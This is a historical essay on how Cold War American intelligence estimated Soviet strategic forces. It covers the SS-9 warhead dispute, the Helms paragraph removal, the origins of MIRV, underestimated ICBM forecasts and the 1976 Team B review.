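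The Air Force may have held back its list out of ordinary secrecy, just as the CIA had kept U-2 photographs from many analysts. But the Air Force also had a good reason to avoid having the list checked, because most of the suspected sites that the review examined turned out to be doubtful or worthless. While the list stayed private, the Air Force could cite it without defending each entry.

The CIA had no missile program to promote, but it still had an interest in the outcome. Kaplan writes that its analysts were eager to work on Soviet strategic weapons, which was the exciting work, and that challenging the Air Force was the best way to get it. The analysts were right about the bombers, but their interest is a reason to check the CIA's corrections as carefully as the Air Force's forecasts.

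### Low opinions of Soviet science

Some historians argue that Americans went on underrating Soviet science well into the 1950s. On their account, officials blamed many things for their surprise at the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 but would not accept that Soviet science might be strong, and this refusal continued to weaken OSI's work. If they are right, American analysts did not simply exaggerate everything Soviet.

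Brewer fits that description, but the CIA as a whole fits it less well. Hillenkoetter credited Soviet scientists with the bomb within weeks of its detection. Opinions in the following years varied so widely that, as Weber puts it, the question was whether the Soviets were "midgets or 10 feet tall". OSI tried to answer it by studying Soviet education and counting graduates. It briefed the National Security Council on the growing number of Soviet scientists and engineers in October 1953, and Dulles gave a speech about them at Columbia University the following June. CIA's *Capabilities and Trends of Soviet Science and Technology*, an intelligence estimate, put the number of living Soviet graduates in scientific and technical subjects at about four-fifths of the American number. Counting graduates does not measure how good they are, but OSI also told Congress in June 1957, four months before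 Sputnik, that the Soviets could launch a satellite at any time. The claim that the CIA persistently underrated the Soviets is therefore more convincing for the first few years after 1949 than for the mid-1950s.

Americans could hold a low opinion of Soviet science and still exaggerate their forecasts of Soviet forces, since a dictatorship that seemed bad at inventing weapons might seem very good at mass-producing them. American forecasts put the first Soviet atomic bomb too late, and overestimated how many bombers or missiles the Soviets would build after testing one. Parochialism can't easily explain the error about the bomb, because no service had an obvious budget to gain from predicting that it would come late.

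### One judge or several?

One argument for a single central judge is that somebody must be able to demand all the evidence, as McFarland did in 1960. A body that buys no weapons also has less reason to inflate a threat. And when several agencies publish different numbers, politicians can choose the one they like, as Senator Symington did with the Air Force's.

But a central judge can also be wrong, with nobody in a position to say so. Atomic energy was the most centralized field of American intelligence, and when the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, its specialists were still predicting one for 1953. Joshua Rovner makes a related point about Germany in Jackson and colleagues. British codebreakers, who worked on many subjects, read thousands of German messages and found no convincing sign of a bomb program. The Americans gave this little weight, partly because they could not see the source.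 Rovner suspects that General Groves's intelligence staff, which existed to look for a German bomb, was slow to consider that there might not be one.

The bomber gap is the best argument for competition. The rules made the Air Force alone responsible for judging Soviet aircraft production, and the CIA economists who corrected it had no authority to do so. If they had kept to their assigned subjects, the forecast of 500 Bison bombers might have lasted longer. CIA scientists also noticed in 1958 that the Soviets had almost stopped testing ICBMs, although the agency did not change its forecast at once.

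Competing agencies correct each other's mistakes only if they reason differently. In 1960 the agencies disagreed bitterly about Soviet missiles, but they all assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, and none of them corrected the mistake. The best arrangement in these cases was the one McFarland's committee reached that spring, in which the agencies pooled their evidence but remained free to disagree about what it meant. In 1976 the CIA went further and let a team of outside critics write a rival estimate.

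Neither arrangement could make up for missing evidence. In 1954 OSI assembled a special team on Soviet missiles, which worked for several months but reached no startling conclusions. In April 1960 the CIA tried again with about 30 analysts under Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow. Inlow had already warned that doubling or tripling the staff would probably not speed up the work much. After six months, Proctor reported that the group had made no major breakthrough and could not yet expect one.

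Inviting outside scientists was not enough to solve the problem, either. From 1951 OSI consulted a panel of eminent scientists in Boston that included the first three presidential science advisers. According to Weber, OSI gained influential friends but little usable advice, because the members had only two or three hours to consider a complex problem and sketchy evidence. The Hyland panel of missile experts was more useful in 1959, when it met for three days to answer specific questions about Soviet testing.

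## The 1969 dispute over warheads on the Soviet SS-9 missile

By the late 1960s, American satellites could count Soviet missile silos. Forecasts of the future Soviet missile force were now too low, but the intelligence agencies argued less about how many missiles existed than about what they carried. On 23 August 1968, the Soviet Union began testing its largest ICBM, the SS-9, with three warheads instead of one.

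If the SS-9's three warheads could only fall together in a fixed pattern, the missile carried a multiple reentry vehicle, or MRV. If the Soviets could aim each warhead at its own target, it carried a multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, and about 330 SS-9s would carry enough warheads to attack all 1,000 of America's Minuteman silos. The distinction was urgent because in early 1969 President Richard Nixon asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system meant to protect those silos by shooting down incoming warheads.

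### What a test flight reveals

Foreign analysts who intercept a test missile's telemetry, the readings it radios to its engineers, must first work out which channel carries which measurement. Acceleration is one of the most useful measurements because it shows how many stages the missile has and how long each one burns. It rises as the missile burns fuel and gets lighter, drops when an engine shuts down, and rises again when the next stage ignites.

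Acceleration also helps analysts to weigh the warhead. An engine with thrust F gives a mass m an acceleration of a = F/m. If two missiles have the same last stage, with the same thrust, then just before the engine stops

m2/m1 = a1/a2

Suppose that the empty stage and its warhead weigh 10 tonnes in the first flight and accelerate at 60 meters per second squared. If the stage and warhead in the second flight accelerate at 50, they weigh 12 tonnes, so the second warhead is 2 tonnes heavier. These numbers are invented. For the SS-9, analysts concluded that each of the three warheads weighed about 4,000 pounds.

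Radar tracks the missile from outside and can show how many objects separate from it, and when. Once the engines stop, analysts can calculate a warhead's path from its speed and direction. If the warhead leaves that path above the atmosphere, something has pushed it. Crews on ships can observe the end of the flight. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* describes a test on 18 April 1969 in which the Soviets fired an SS-9 into the Pacific, where four of their ships waited in a large rectangle with an American destroyer inside it.

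Flight tests can leave much about a missile unknown. K. Wayne Smith attached extracts from the 1968 and 1969 National Intelligence Estimates to *SS-9 Tests* (1970), a memorandum to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. The 1969 estimate discussed a new missile that the Soviets had flown 2,900 nautical miles from Plesetsk. Analysts knew that its second stage burned liquid fuel, but not what the first stage burned, so they could not say how far the missile could fly.

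The drafters were confident they would notice Soviet efforts to improve accuracy, but doubted they could measure the result. One difficulty is that an observer can see where a warhead lands without knowing exactly where its designers aimed it.

### A fixed pattern or separate targets

Most MIRVs use a small powered platform called a bus. After the main engines stop, the bus turns to the right heading, releases one warhead, fires its own engines to change course slightly, and releases the next. A maneuver between releases would therefore have been the clearest evidence of a MIRV. In the seven SS-9 tests up to 22 May 1969, the warheads followed simple ballistic paths after release. They had no guidance of their own, but the Soviets might still have had a way to vary how the missile released them.

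The 1969 estimate discussed a system in which each missile would drop three unguided warheads in a triangle. The Soviets would adjust the triangle's size, shape and direction to fit three particular silos. According to the estimate, they would have to test different triangles to prove that they could do this, and US intelligence would probably detect those tests.

The spread of the warheads was weaker evidence than it seemed. A warhead that leaves the missile with a sideways speed of 10 meters per second, about a sprinter's speed, will land roughly six miles (10 kilometers) from where it would otherwise have fallen. The Minuteman silos were at least seven miles apart, according to Time, so a simple device that pushed the warheads gently apart could produce a spread of about that size.

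Even with a similar spread, the warheads might not hit silos. Time reported that a five-megaton explosion had to be within a mile of a silo to destroy it. Suppose silos stand seven miles apart on a square grid, one for every 49 square miles. The area within a mile of a silo is 3.1 square miles. If the missile aims its first warhead at one silo and the others fall at random in the field, each of the others has only about a 6 percent chance of landing close enough to another silo. An attacker could look for groups of silos that happened to fit a fixed triangle, but would need to change the triangle to attack most of the force.

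| Evidence from the seven tests | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| Warheads flew without guidance after release | They did not steer themselves, but the missile might vary their pattern |
| The release mechanism was more elaborate than a simple MRV needed | The Soviets might intend to vary the pattern |
| The spread was about the same as the distance between Minuteman silos | Little, since a fixed pattern could have the same spread |
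| The pattern varied very slightly between tests | Either deliberate adjustment or ordinary scatter |
| No test showed the changes of pattern needed to attack many silos | The Soviets had not demonstrated separate aiming |

The CIA thought that the missile carried an MRV. The estimate suggested that the Soviets might have wanted one to counter Nike-Zeus, an ABM that the United States was developing when they started the work several years earlier. Nike-Zeus had a small warhead and needed to physically destroy each incoming warhead, so three warheads would have worked well against it. But a simple MRV was less effective than one large warhead against a single hardened target such as a silo.

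In a footnote, the intelligence chiefs of the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's analytical agency) called the adjustable system the more plausible explanation. They argued that the SS-9 was the most accurate Soviet ICBM and that its designers had clearly tried to preserve that accuracy with three warheads. They also argued that three aimed warheads would multiply the effective size of the force, and that the spread matched the silos. But they conceded that the tests had not demonstrated "the specific variations required". Most of their argument explained why the Soviets would find such a weapon useful and did not show that they had one.

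Laird told Nixon that with three warheads the SS-9 could reach most of the Minuteman bases but not the big cities on the East and West coasts, which also made it look more like a weapon for attacking silos. But a heavier load shortens any missile's range, whatever its purpose.

The agencies' positions did not always match their budget interests. The Army was to run Safeguard and had the most to gain from a Soviet threat to the silos, yet its intelligence chief did not join the footnote. In the main text, the drafters took neither side and wrote that they could not estimate with confidence which system the Soviets were developing.

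### The pressure on Helms

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, wanted a more definite answer. *Richard Helms as Director of Central Intelligence* (Hathaway and Smith, 1993), a CIA history, gives the fullest account of what followed. Its co-author Russell Jack Smith ran the agency's analysis in 1969 and took part in the dispute, so the book gives mainly the CIA's view.

In March, Russell Jack Smith warned Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, that Laird had told a Senate committee that the SS-9 had capabilities that the CIA's evidence indicated it lacked. By June, Pentagon officials were complaining that CIA officers were undermining Safeguard at Georgetown cocktail parties. Helms forbade his officers to take any public position on Safeguard. He also told his analysts to tear up their old papers and start again, so that they would not become too attached to their conclusions.

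The agencies finished a new paper on the SS-9 that month, with several dissents. Kissinger summoned Russell Jack Smith and Abbot Smith, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, and told them he found the CIA's evidence unconvincing. He asked them to reorganize the paper and include more of the arguments on each side. Abbot Smith rewrote it but kept its conclusion.

Nixon made the dispute public at a press conference the same month. He said the warheads had splashed down in a pattern, and that "its footprints indicate that it just happens to fall in somewhat the precise area" of the Minuteman silos. Time called this another disclosure of secret intelligence meant to help Safeguard through Congress. It also reported that Laird himself had said the Soviets could not yet launch MIRVs.

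Laird later argued that the distinction between unguided warheads and MIRVs hardly mattered, telling a television audience that the Soviets could plan the footprints of unguided warheads to destroy the Minuteman fields as completely as MIRVs would. This could be true only if the footprints matched the layout of the silos, which was the point in dispute. The Pentagon also suggested that the Soviets might retarget missiles after the first ones had landed. CIA analysts thought this was beyond even American engineers, and Carl Duckett, head of the CIA's science directorate, called the Pentagon's analysts "The Inventors".

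Pentagon officials kept the conclusion that the SS-9 threatened Minuteman and changed their argument for it whenever the evidence went against them. It is sensible for military planners to consider several ways that a rival might attack, but what the officials did was close to what Sherman Kent had called working downward from the top of the pyramid.

### The paragraph that Helms removed

The last clash was over Soviet intentions. In a paragraph of the draft annual NIE on Soviet attack forces, the Board judged that the Soviets were unlikely to seek a first-strike capability, the power to prevent effective American retaliation by attacking first. It reasoned that the cost would be prohibitive, the military task was almost impossibly complicated, and Soviet leaders would expect the United States to match each step they took.

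*Soviet Nuclear Intentions* (The Press, 1969), a newspaper report of 19 June based on a leak, said that an earlier NIE had already ruled out both the capability and the intention for the foreseeable future, reportedly without a dissenting footnote. But Laird's case for Safeguard depended on the opposite view, and a Pentagon official let Helms know indirectly that the paragraph contradicted what Laird had said in public.

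At a meeting of the agency heads on 4 September 1969, Helms announced that he would withdraw the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence chief dissented and restored the paragraph as a footnote, so readers could still find the CIA's argument, but under his department's name.

Helms always denied that he had given in. He said that an NIE was the Director's own paper, that changes to a draft were normal, and that the Pentagon had "a legitimate point". He also feared that Nixon's officials would stop reading estimates they considered partisan. He believed that McNamara, under Johnson, would have been just as unwilling to accept an estimate saying the Soviets were seeking a first strike.

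Abbot Smith disagreed that the change was normal. He called it the only time politicians had made his office alter a finished estimate, and later wondered whether he should have resigned. But he did not blame Helms, and he said the paragraph was not very important because the estimate made the same point elsewhere.

The removal was a clear case of politicization, because a Cabinet member objected to a judgment that contradicted his policy and the Director took it out. Its practical effect was smaller than some accounts suggest, because the decisive Senate vote on Safeguard was in August and Helms did not remove the paragraph until September. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA* overstates the effect by describing a White House that had to force the CIA to change its estimate to win Congress's approval for Safeguard. Helms also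 did not change the CIA's position on the warheads. The removal mainly damaged the confidence of his own analysts, who could expect similar pressure the next time.

Helms did stand by his analysts in 1972, when the Pentagon disputed the CIA's view that the Soviets had not yet decided whether to seek a meaningful advantage in strategic weapons.

Kissinger asked that future estimates set out in full the evidence behind their judgments. This was a reasonable request, because a reader who saw the evidence on the SS-9 could learn that even the officers who believed its warheads could be aimed separately admitted that the Soviets had not demonstrated this. Hathaway and Smith regret the request because it let Kissinger's staff take over deciding what the evidence meant.

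### Who was right about the SS-9

The Soviets had made 17 tests of the three-warhead SS-9 by April 1970. In November, Helms told Kissinger that this number of tests usually made up a complete Soviet development program. The intelligence chiefs who believed in an adjustable pattern had expected a system that could be ready by late 1970, but the Soviets never demonstrated one on this missile.

The Soviets first tested MIRVs in 1973, on new missiles. That year James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, announced that they had succeeded "in recent weeks", according to Time. *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (Weiss 1973), a State Department memorandum of 21 September, already refers to three new Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs. Hathaway and Smith date the first test to 1974, which must be wrong. They may have confused it with the first deployment.

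The CIA was therefore right about the SS-9, and its 1969 judgment that the Soviets could not produce a MIRV before 1974 was close. But the evidence was never strong enough to rule out the Pentagon's reading, and History News Network overstates the CIA's certainty by presenting it as having known in 1969 that the Soviets had not tested MIRVs. The estimate left the question open, and it correctly predicted that the Soviets would eventually deploy MIRVs unless an arms agreement prevented it.

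A well-placed Soviet source might not have settled the dispute sooner. CIA's *Response to Soviet MIRV Claim* discusses a later statement that Soviet missiles carried three MIRVs, which was puzzling because the new Soviet MIRV missiles were still in flight tests. The likely explanation was that the Soviets used one Russian expression, roughly "separating warhead", for both MRVs and MIRVs. They were then deploying a smaller missile with a three-warhead MRV.

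Laird's fear about the Minuteman silos was more accurate as a long-term forecast. The Defense Department's official history describes the accurate Soviet MIRVs of the following years as an emerging threat to Minuteman. But Laird had presented this danger of the later 1970s as already evident in the SS-9 tests.

### Safeguard and the lost chance to limit MIRVs

Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. Its supporters had needed a simple argument for it. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 5 March, David Packard, Laird's deputy, said there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead" with missile defense. The SS-9 gave supporters that argument, because senators could easily understand the threat from a missile that seemed designed to destroy American missiles.

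The SS-9 was the administration's main argument for Safeguard, and with a margin of one vote, it may have decided the result by moving a single senator. But the CIA's opposing view had leaked by June, so the senators had heard both sides. Some may have voted for Safeguard to have something to trade in the coming arms talks with the Soviet Union, and Nixon did give up most of it in the ABM Treaty of 1972.

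The chance to limit MIRVs was probably more important. The United States had been testing its own since 1968 and planned to put them on the Minuteman III and the Poseidon submarine missile. Time calculated that this would raise the number of American missile warheads from 2,700 to more than 8,000 by the mid-1970s.

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) explains why time was short. Each country could observe the other's missile tests, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody could tell from outside whether it held one warhead or a dozen. A ban on testing could therefore be checked, but checking a ban on deployment would have required inspectors to open the missiles, which the Soviets would almost certainly have refused. Once either side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume it was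 deploying them. The committee members who held hearings that summer found no firm evidence that either side had reached this point. The American tests were due to end in June 1970, and 113 members of the House had sponsored resolutions for a moratorium.

The uncertainty about the SS-9 weakened the case for a ban, because a ban would bind only the Americans if the Soviets had already finished testing. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the committee that he could not rule out that the Soviet MIRV, "if it is a MIRV", was ready to deploy.

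A broader ban would have avoided the need to decide whether the SS-9 carried MRVs or MIRVs. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* describes a July 1969 proposal by Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to suspend tests of both kinds if the Soviets started no new missile launchers. Any test with several warheads would then have been a violation.

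Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, blames Nixon and Kissinger for missing the opportunity to limit MIRVs. He argues that they wanted MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would catch up. Gerard Smith had warned in the summer of 1969 that if an agreement left a weapon unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, limited launchers but not MIRVs. Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the agreement's five years even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

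The Soviets began to deploy MIRVs within about two years and added some 500 ICBM warheads a year. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that Americans had thought the Soviets were still five years away. The administration had thus exaggerated the danger of Soviet MIRVs when it wanted Safeguard, then took too little account of that danger when it negotiated the limits.

It is less certain that the Soviets would have accepted a ban. In 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so a halt would have preserved an American lead. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that American officials later used this argument against proposing a ban. But the Soviets might have preferred being behind in tests to facing thousands more American warheads, and the United States never seriously tried to find out.

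### Did overestimates produce the American MIRV?

Some officials defended American MIRVs as a response to Soviet missile defenses. If a country has 600 interceptors and each can stop one warhead, an attacker must send more than 600 warheads to be sure of getting any through, and MIRVs are a cheap way to send more. American analysts had greatly overestimated the Soviet defenses, so if these officials were right, a mistaken estimate helped to start the next round of the arms race.

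American intelligence agencies had overestimated Soviet missile defenses. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969) contains an analysis by a Colonel Wood of the Pentagon's systems analysis office, who found that the agencies had cut their forecasts sharply since late 1965. By 1969 they put the Soviet ABM force at 24 launchers in 1968 and 64 in 1972, although they still thought it might reach about 1,000 by 1976. Planners had designed American forces against the high end of such projections, and against a much larger defense than analysts expected by 1969.

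Wood also found that when forecasts of Soviet defenses fell, the Pentagon slowed the deployment of some weapons but changed its planned forces "only slightly". He calculated that in 1976, even after a Soviet first strike, almost 2,900 reliable American warheads would reach Soviet defenses that had at most about 650 reliable long-range interceptors. If those defenses failed completely, Soviet deaths would rise by only about 1 percent, because the planned attack was already so large. If fear of Soviet defenses had been the main reason for the extra warheads, the lower forecasts should have led to much larger cuts.

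The early history of MIRV points to another motive. In an answer to Senator Mike Mansfield quoted in *The Origin of MIRV*, Foster said that planners in 1961–62 found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles and thought of MIRV as a way for one missile to cover several. They found only later that it would also work against missile defenses. Laird likewise testified that Congress had paid for MIRV research before anyone knew about the Soviet defenses around Moscow.

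Foster's 1969 testimony weakens the account he gave Mansfield, because he told the House committee that the United States had developed multiple warheads to get through Soviet defenses. Laird's point about timing also proves less than he thought, since American officials could have been preparing for Soviet defenses before they discovered any. But other evidence supports Foster's account to Mansfield. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarizes a classified history produced in 1976 by Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The history dates the idea to 1962, when small thermonuclear warheads and rockets that could place several satellites in different orbits made MIRVs practical, and lists a stronger first-strike capability among the expected benefits.

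The Navy's Poseidon fits the missile-defense explanation better. In 1963 its designers began work on replacing the Polaris submarine missile with one that could get through the defenses of Soviet cities. But in November 1964 defense officials told them to add MIRVs and better guidance, which would also let it attack hardened targets such as missile silos.

According to Garwin, the armed services wanted MIRVs because more warheads could destroy more targets, while McNamara wanted them in case the Soviets built a large missile defense. MIRVs also helped McNamara resist the services' demands for more missiles and for an American ABM, because they allowed the existing missiles to cover more targets and showed how easily an attacker could overwhelm a defense.

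The overestimates therefore probably made MIRVs easier to approve and helped to justify the number of warheads, but the United States would very likely have developed MIRVs anyway. The response to the ABM Treaty is some evidence for this. The treaty kept Soviet defenses small, which removed the reason the Pentagon had given Congress for MIRVs, but Garwin recalled that the United States "did not really consider giving them up".

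## Estimates that were too low, and the Team B review of 1976

American intelligence also underestimated Soviet forces at times. In the 1960s the agencies repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would stop adding ICBMs long before it did. Critics blamed the error on a naive view of Soviet aims, and in 1976 a group of them, known as Team B, made its own assessment of the secret evidence.

### The ICBM forecasts of the 1960s

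The Soviet ICBM force leveled off at a little over 200 launchers in the mid-1960s and then grew very quickly as new missiles became available. The table compares forecasts with later counts given by Raymond Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Year of NIE | Date forecast | Forecast of ICBM launchers | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
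| 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | Mid-1971 | 800–1,100 | At least 1,371 |
| 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |
| 1967 | 1972 | 1,000–1,300 | At least 1,371 |

The Soviet force exceeded the top of the forecast range in all seven cases. The Air Force dissented in 1964 with a forecast of 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970, but even the top of that range was about 500 too low. The seven errors were not independent, because the same agencies made all the forecasts within five years and held much the same view of Soviet aims throughout.

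The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* notes that the agencies now underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as they had once overestimated it, but that the error was a far smaller share of the force. Missing half of a large force is a serious error, but in 1957 the agencies had suggested that the Soviets might have 500 missiles by 1961. The Soviets actually had four launchers that year.

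### Wohlstetter's comparison

Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1959 that American bomber bases were vulnerable, made the best-known case that American intelligence underestimated the Soviets. In 1974 he compared American predictions of Soviet strategic forces with what the Soviets later deployed, and argued that the predictions had been consistently too low. His argument challenged the action-reaction account of the arms race, in which exaggerated American fears provoke a Soviet build-up. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, cites Wohlstetter for the view that the term "arms race" is as misleading as it is informative. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) based its criticism of the action-reaction account on both men's work.

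A writer in The New York Review of Books replied that the Soviet threat had very rarely exceeded the estimated worst case, and that officials usually overestimated it. The table shows that this is wrong for ICBMs in the 1960s, though it describes other years and weapons better.

The result depends heavily on which years and weapons one counts. A comparison that starts in 1963 rather than 1957 leaves out the missile gap. The agencies also underestimated medium-range missiles. In February 1960 they expected the Soviets to deploy 250 launchers, but the Soviets eventually had 709. However, in 1954 they had predicted that the Soviets would have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, and the Soviets never acquired more than about 70. After Wohlstetter wrote, the agencies mostly overestimated. From 1978 to 1985, according to Garthoff, even their lowest forecasts of Soviet missile warheads were above the actual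 number.

Wohlstetter's evidence therefore refutes the claim that American intelligence always exaggerated. It is weaker evidence against the action-reaction account because of the order of events. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1964, after years of high forecasts and before it was clear that the low ones had failed. The United States added 1,060 strategic missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. The Soviets may have planned their build-up anyway, but the timing is also consistent with a response to the American one. Garthoff criticizes the estimators for rarely considering that American weapons might affect Soviet plans. If they did, forecasters who ignored the effect would have predicted too few Soviet missiles.

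### Why the forecasts were too low

Satellites could photograph silos while the Soviets were still building them, so forecasts for the next year or two were good. But a forecast made in 1964 for 1970 had to include silos the Soviets had not yet started, so analysts had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted.

U.S. intelligence analysts thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would settle for fewer than the United States had. In their October 1964 estimate, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they reasoned that the Soviets could not easily afford a large build-up and knew that the United States would detect one and match or exceed it.

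Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts assumed that the Soviets shared the American theory that a few hundred well-protected missiles are enough, and overlooked how many the United States had chosen to build. Their forecasts would have been better if they had assumed that the Soviets would copy the American number.

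The embarrassment of the missile gap may also have made analysts wary of high numbers, though the forecasts of September 1961 and July 1962 were still somewhat too high. The pause in Soviet deployment in the mid-1960s was a more immediate reason to expect a modest force.

Soviet leaders may also not yet have made some of the decisions that the analysts were trying to predict, in which case no photograph or agent could have revealed them. The 1964 estimate is dated 8 October, six days before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. His successors expanded Soviet forces of all kinds.

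The United States could still retaliate despite the low forecasts. It had stopped adding missiles but was putting several warheads on each, and in 1980 it had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. But the forecasts damaged the reputation of the estimates. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States and were replacing them with larger and more accurate ones. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, asked why anyone should trust the CIA's view of what the missiles were for.

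### The Team B exercise

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed that the NIEs still underestimated Soviet weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes how the board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed a competing analysis to President Gerald Ford in August 1975. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an NIE then in preparation. The board did so, found weaknesses, and repeated its proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

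Bush and the board set up three outside teams. One studied Soviet missile accuracy, another studied Soviet air defenses, and the third studied Soviet objectives. People usually mean the third when they say Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that team. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of RAND; and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz were among the advisers.

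The team had twelve weeks to study the same secret data the official estimators had. It heard briefings from Sherman Kent and from George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief who had once looked for missiles in monasteries. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), described the team's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the NIEs suggested. The report acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately chosen members who already took a darker view of the Soviet threat.

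Team B argued that the estimators relied too much on photographs and intercepted signals, which could not show what weapons were for, and assumed that Soviet leaders shared the general American view that nuclear war would be mutual suicide. But Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union was building shelters and protecting its command posts. Team B also objected that the estimators judged each program separately and so missed the programs' combined effect. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and might expect to have enough of it within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

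This was a reasonable hypothesis to test, but Team B then used its view of Soviet aims to interpret ambiguous evidence about weapons, and counted the results as support for that view.

### The Backfire bomber

The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets meant their new Backfire bomber for targets in Europe and China or in the United States. Most thought the bomber could reach a target about 2,800 miles away and return without refueling. A new CIA analysis gave a much shorter distance, 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles.

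Team B considered this dispute academic because the Backfires had probes for refueling in flight. It noted that the United States planned to use its own FB-111, which had an even shorter range, against Soviet targets by refueling it several times. The comparison showed what the Soviets could do with the Backfire, but using it as evidence of what they intended was mirror-imaging, the same error Team B accused the CIA of making. Team B acknowledged contrary evidence, including the lack of a large Soviet tanker fleet and how little the crews practiced refueling.

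Team B also argued that the Soviets would probably build perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and that these, together with a smaller attack plane, the Fencer, would be too many for targets near the Soviet Union alone. The Soviets had 235 Backfires in 1984, according to Garthoff, and deployed them for missions around their own borders, as the CIA had expected. This part of Team B's case failed because it used a forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions, and the forecast was wrong.

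### Submarine detection and missing evidence

Missile submarines were the hardest American force for the Soviets to destroy in a first strike, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The NIEs judged that the Soviets were unlikely to solve this problem within ten years. Team B called this overconfident. The Soviets were spending heavily on ways to find submarines other than by sound, such as detecting magnetic disturbances or wakes, and the Americans had done little such work themselves. It was fair to say that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

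Team B wrote that, given so much research, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems. It did not give enough weight to the simpler explanation that the research had not worked. Garthoff reports that the threat never arose.

A short calculation shows what is wrong with this inference. Let O be the odds that a secret system exists before anyone looks for it, and let q be the chance that a search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the odds become

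O × (1 − q)

Suppose analysts start with a 20 percent chance that the system exists, or odds of 1 to 4, and a search would have a 60 percent chance of finding it if it did. After a failed search, the odds fall to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. If the rival can hide the system perfectly, the search has no chance of finding it and the probability stays at 20 percent. Better concealment makes a failed search weaker evidence against the system, but a failed search is never evidence for it, because a search is at least as likely to fail when the system does not exist as when it does.

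Silence can be evidence of a secret program when it is unusual. If a country's nuclear physicists all stop publishing at once, a secret program may be the best explanation, because that silence is more likely with a program than without one. The lack of a working submarine detector was not unusual, because difficult research often produces nothing.

### Was Team B right about mirror-imaging?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review of the NIEs legitimate and the two technical teams clearly useful. It criticized the team on Soviet objectives because the choice of members had predetermined the result. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

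Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without judging its accuracy.

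Team B does badly by Wallop's standard. Garthoff concludes that virtually all its criticisms of the 1976 NIE proved wrong. He had once worked on the estimates, so he is not a neutral judge, but the Backfire numbers and the record on military spending support him. Team B correctly pointed out that the CIA had greatly underestimated the Soviet military budget. New evidence suggested that the 1970 budget was about twice as large as the agency had thought. But Team B then claimed that the civilian economy did not limit Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to in the foreseeable future. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

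Team B's defenders have a stronger case about mirror-imaging. The 1969 NIE moved medium-range forces into a separate category and explained that American military planners classified their own forces in much the same way. But Soviet leaders, who faced American aircraft based in Europe, did not consider those forces secondary. Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging caused the agencies to underestimate Soviet medium-range forces for years.

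But showing that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans does not establish what they thought. Plans to win a nuclear war are weak evidence of a wish to start one, because military planners are supposed to prepare for wars their governments hope to avoid. *Team B*, a defense of the exercise written ten years later, recalls a senior American official who thought that failing to prepare to win a war would be grounds for impeaching him, and a Soviet general could have seen his own duty the same way.

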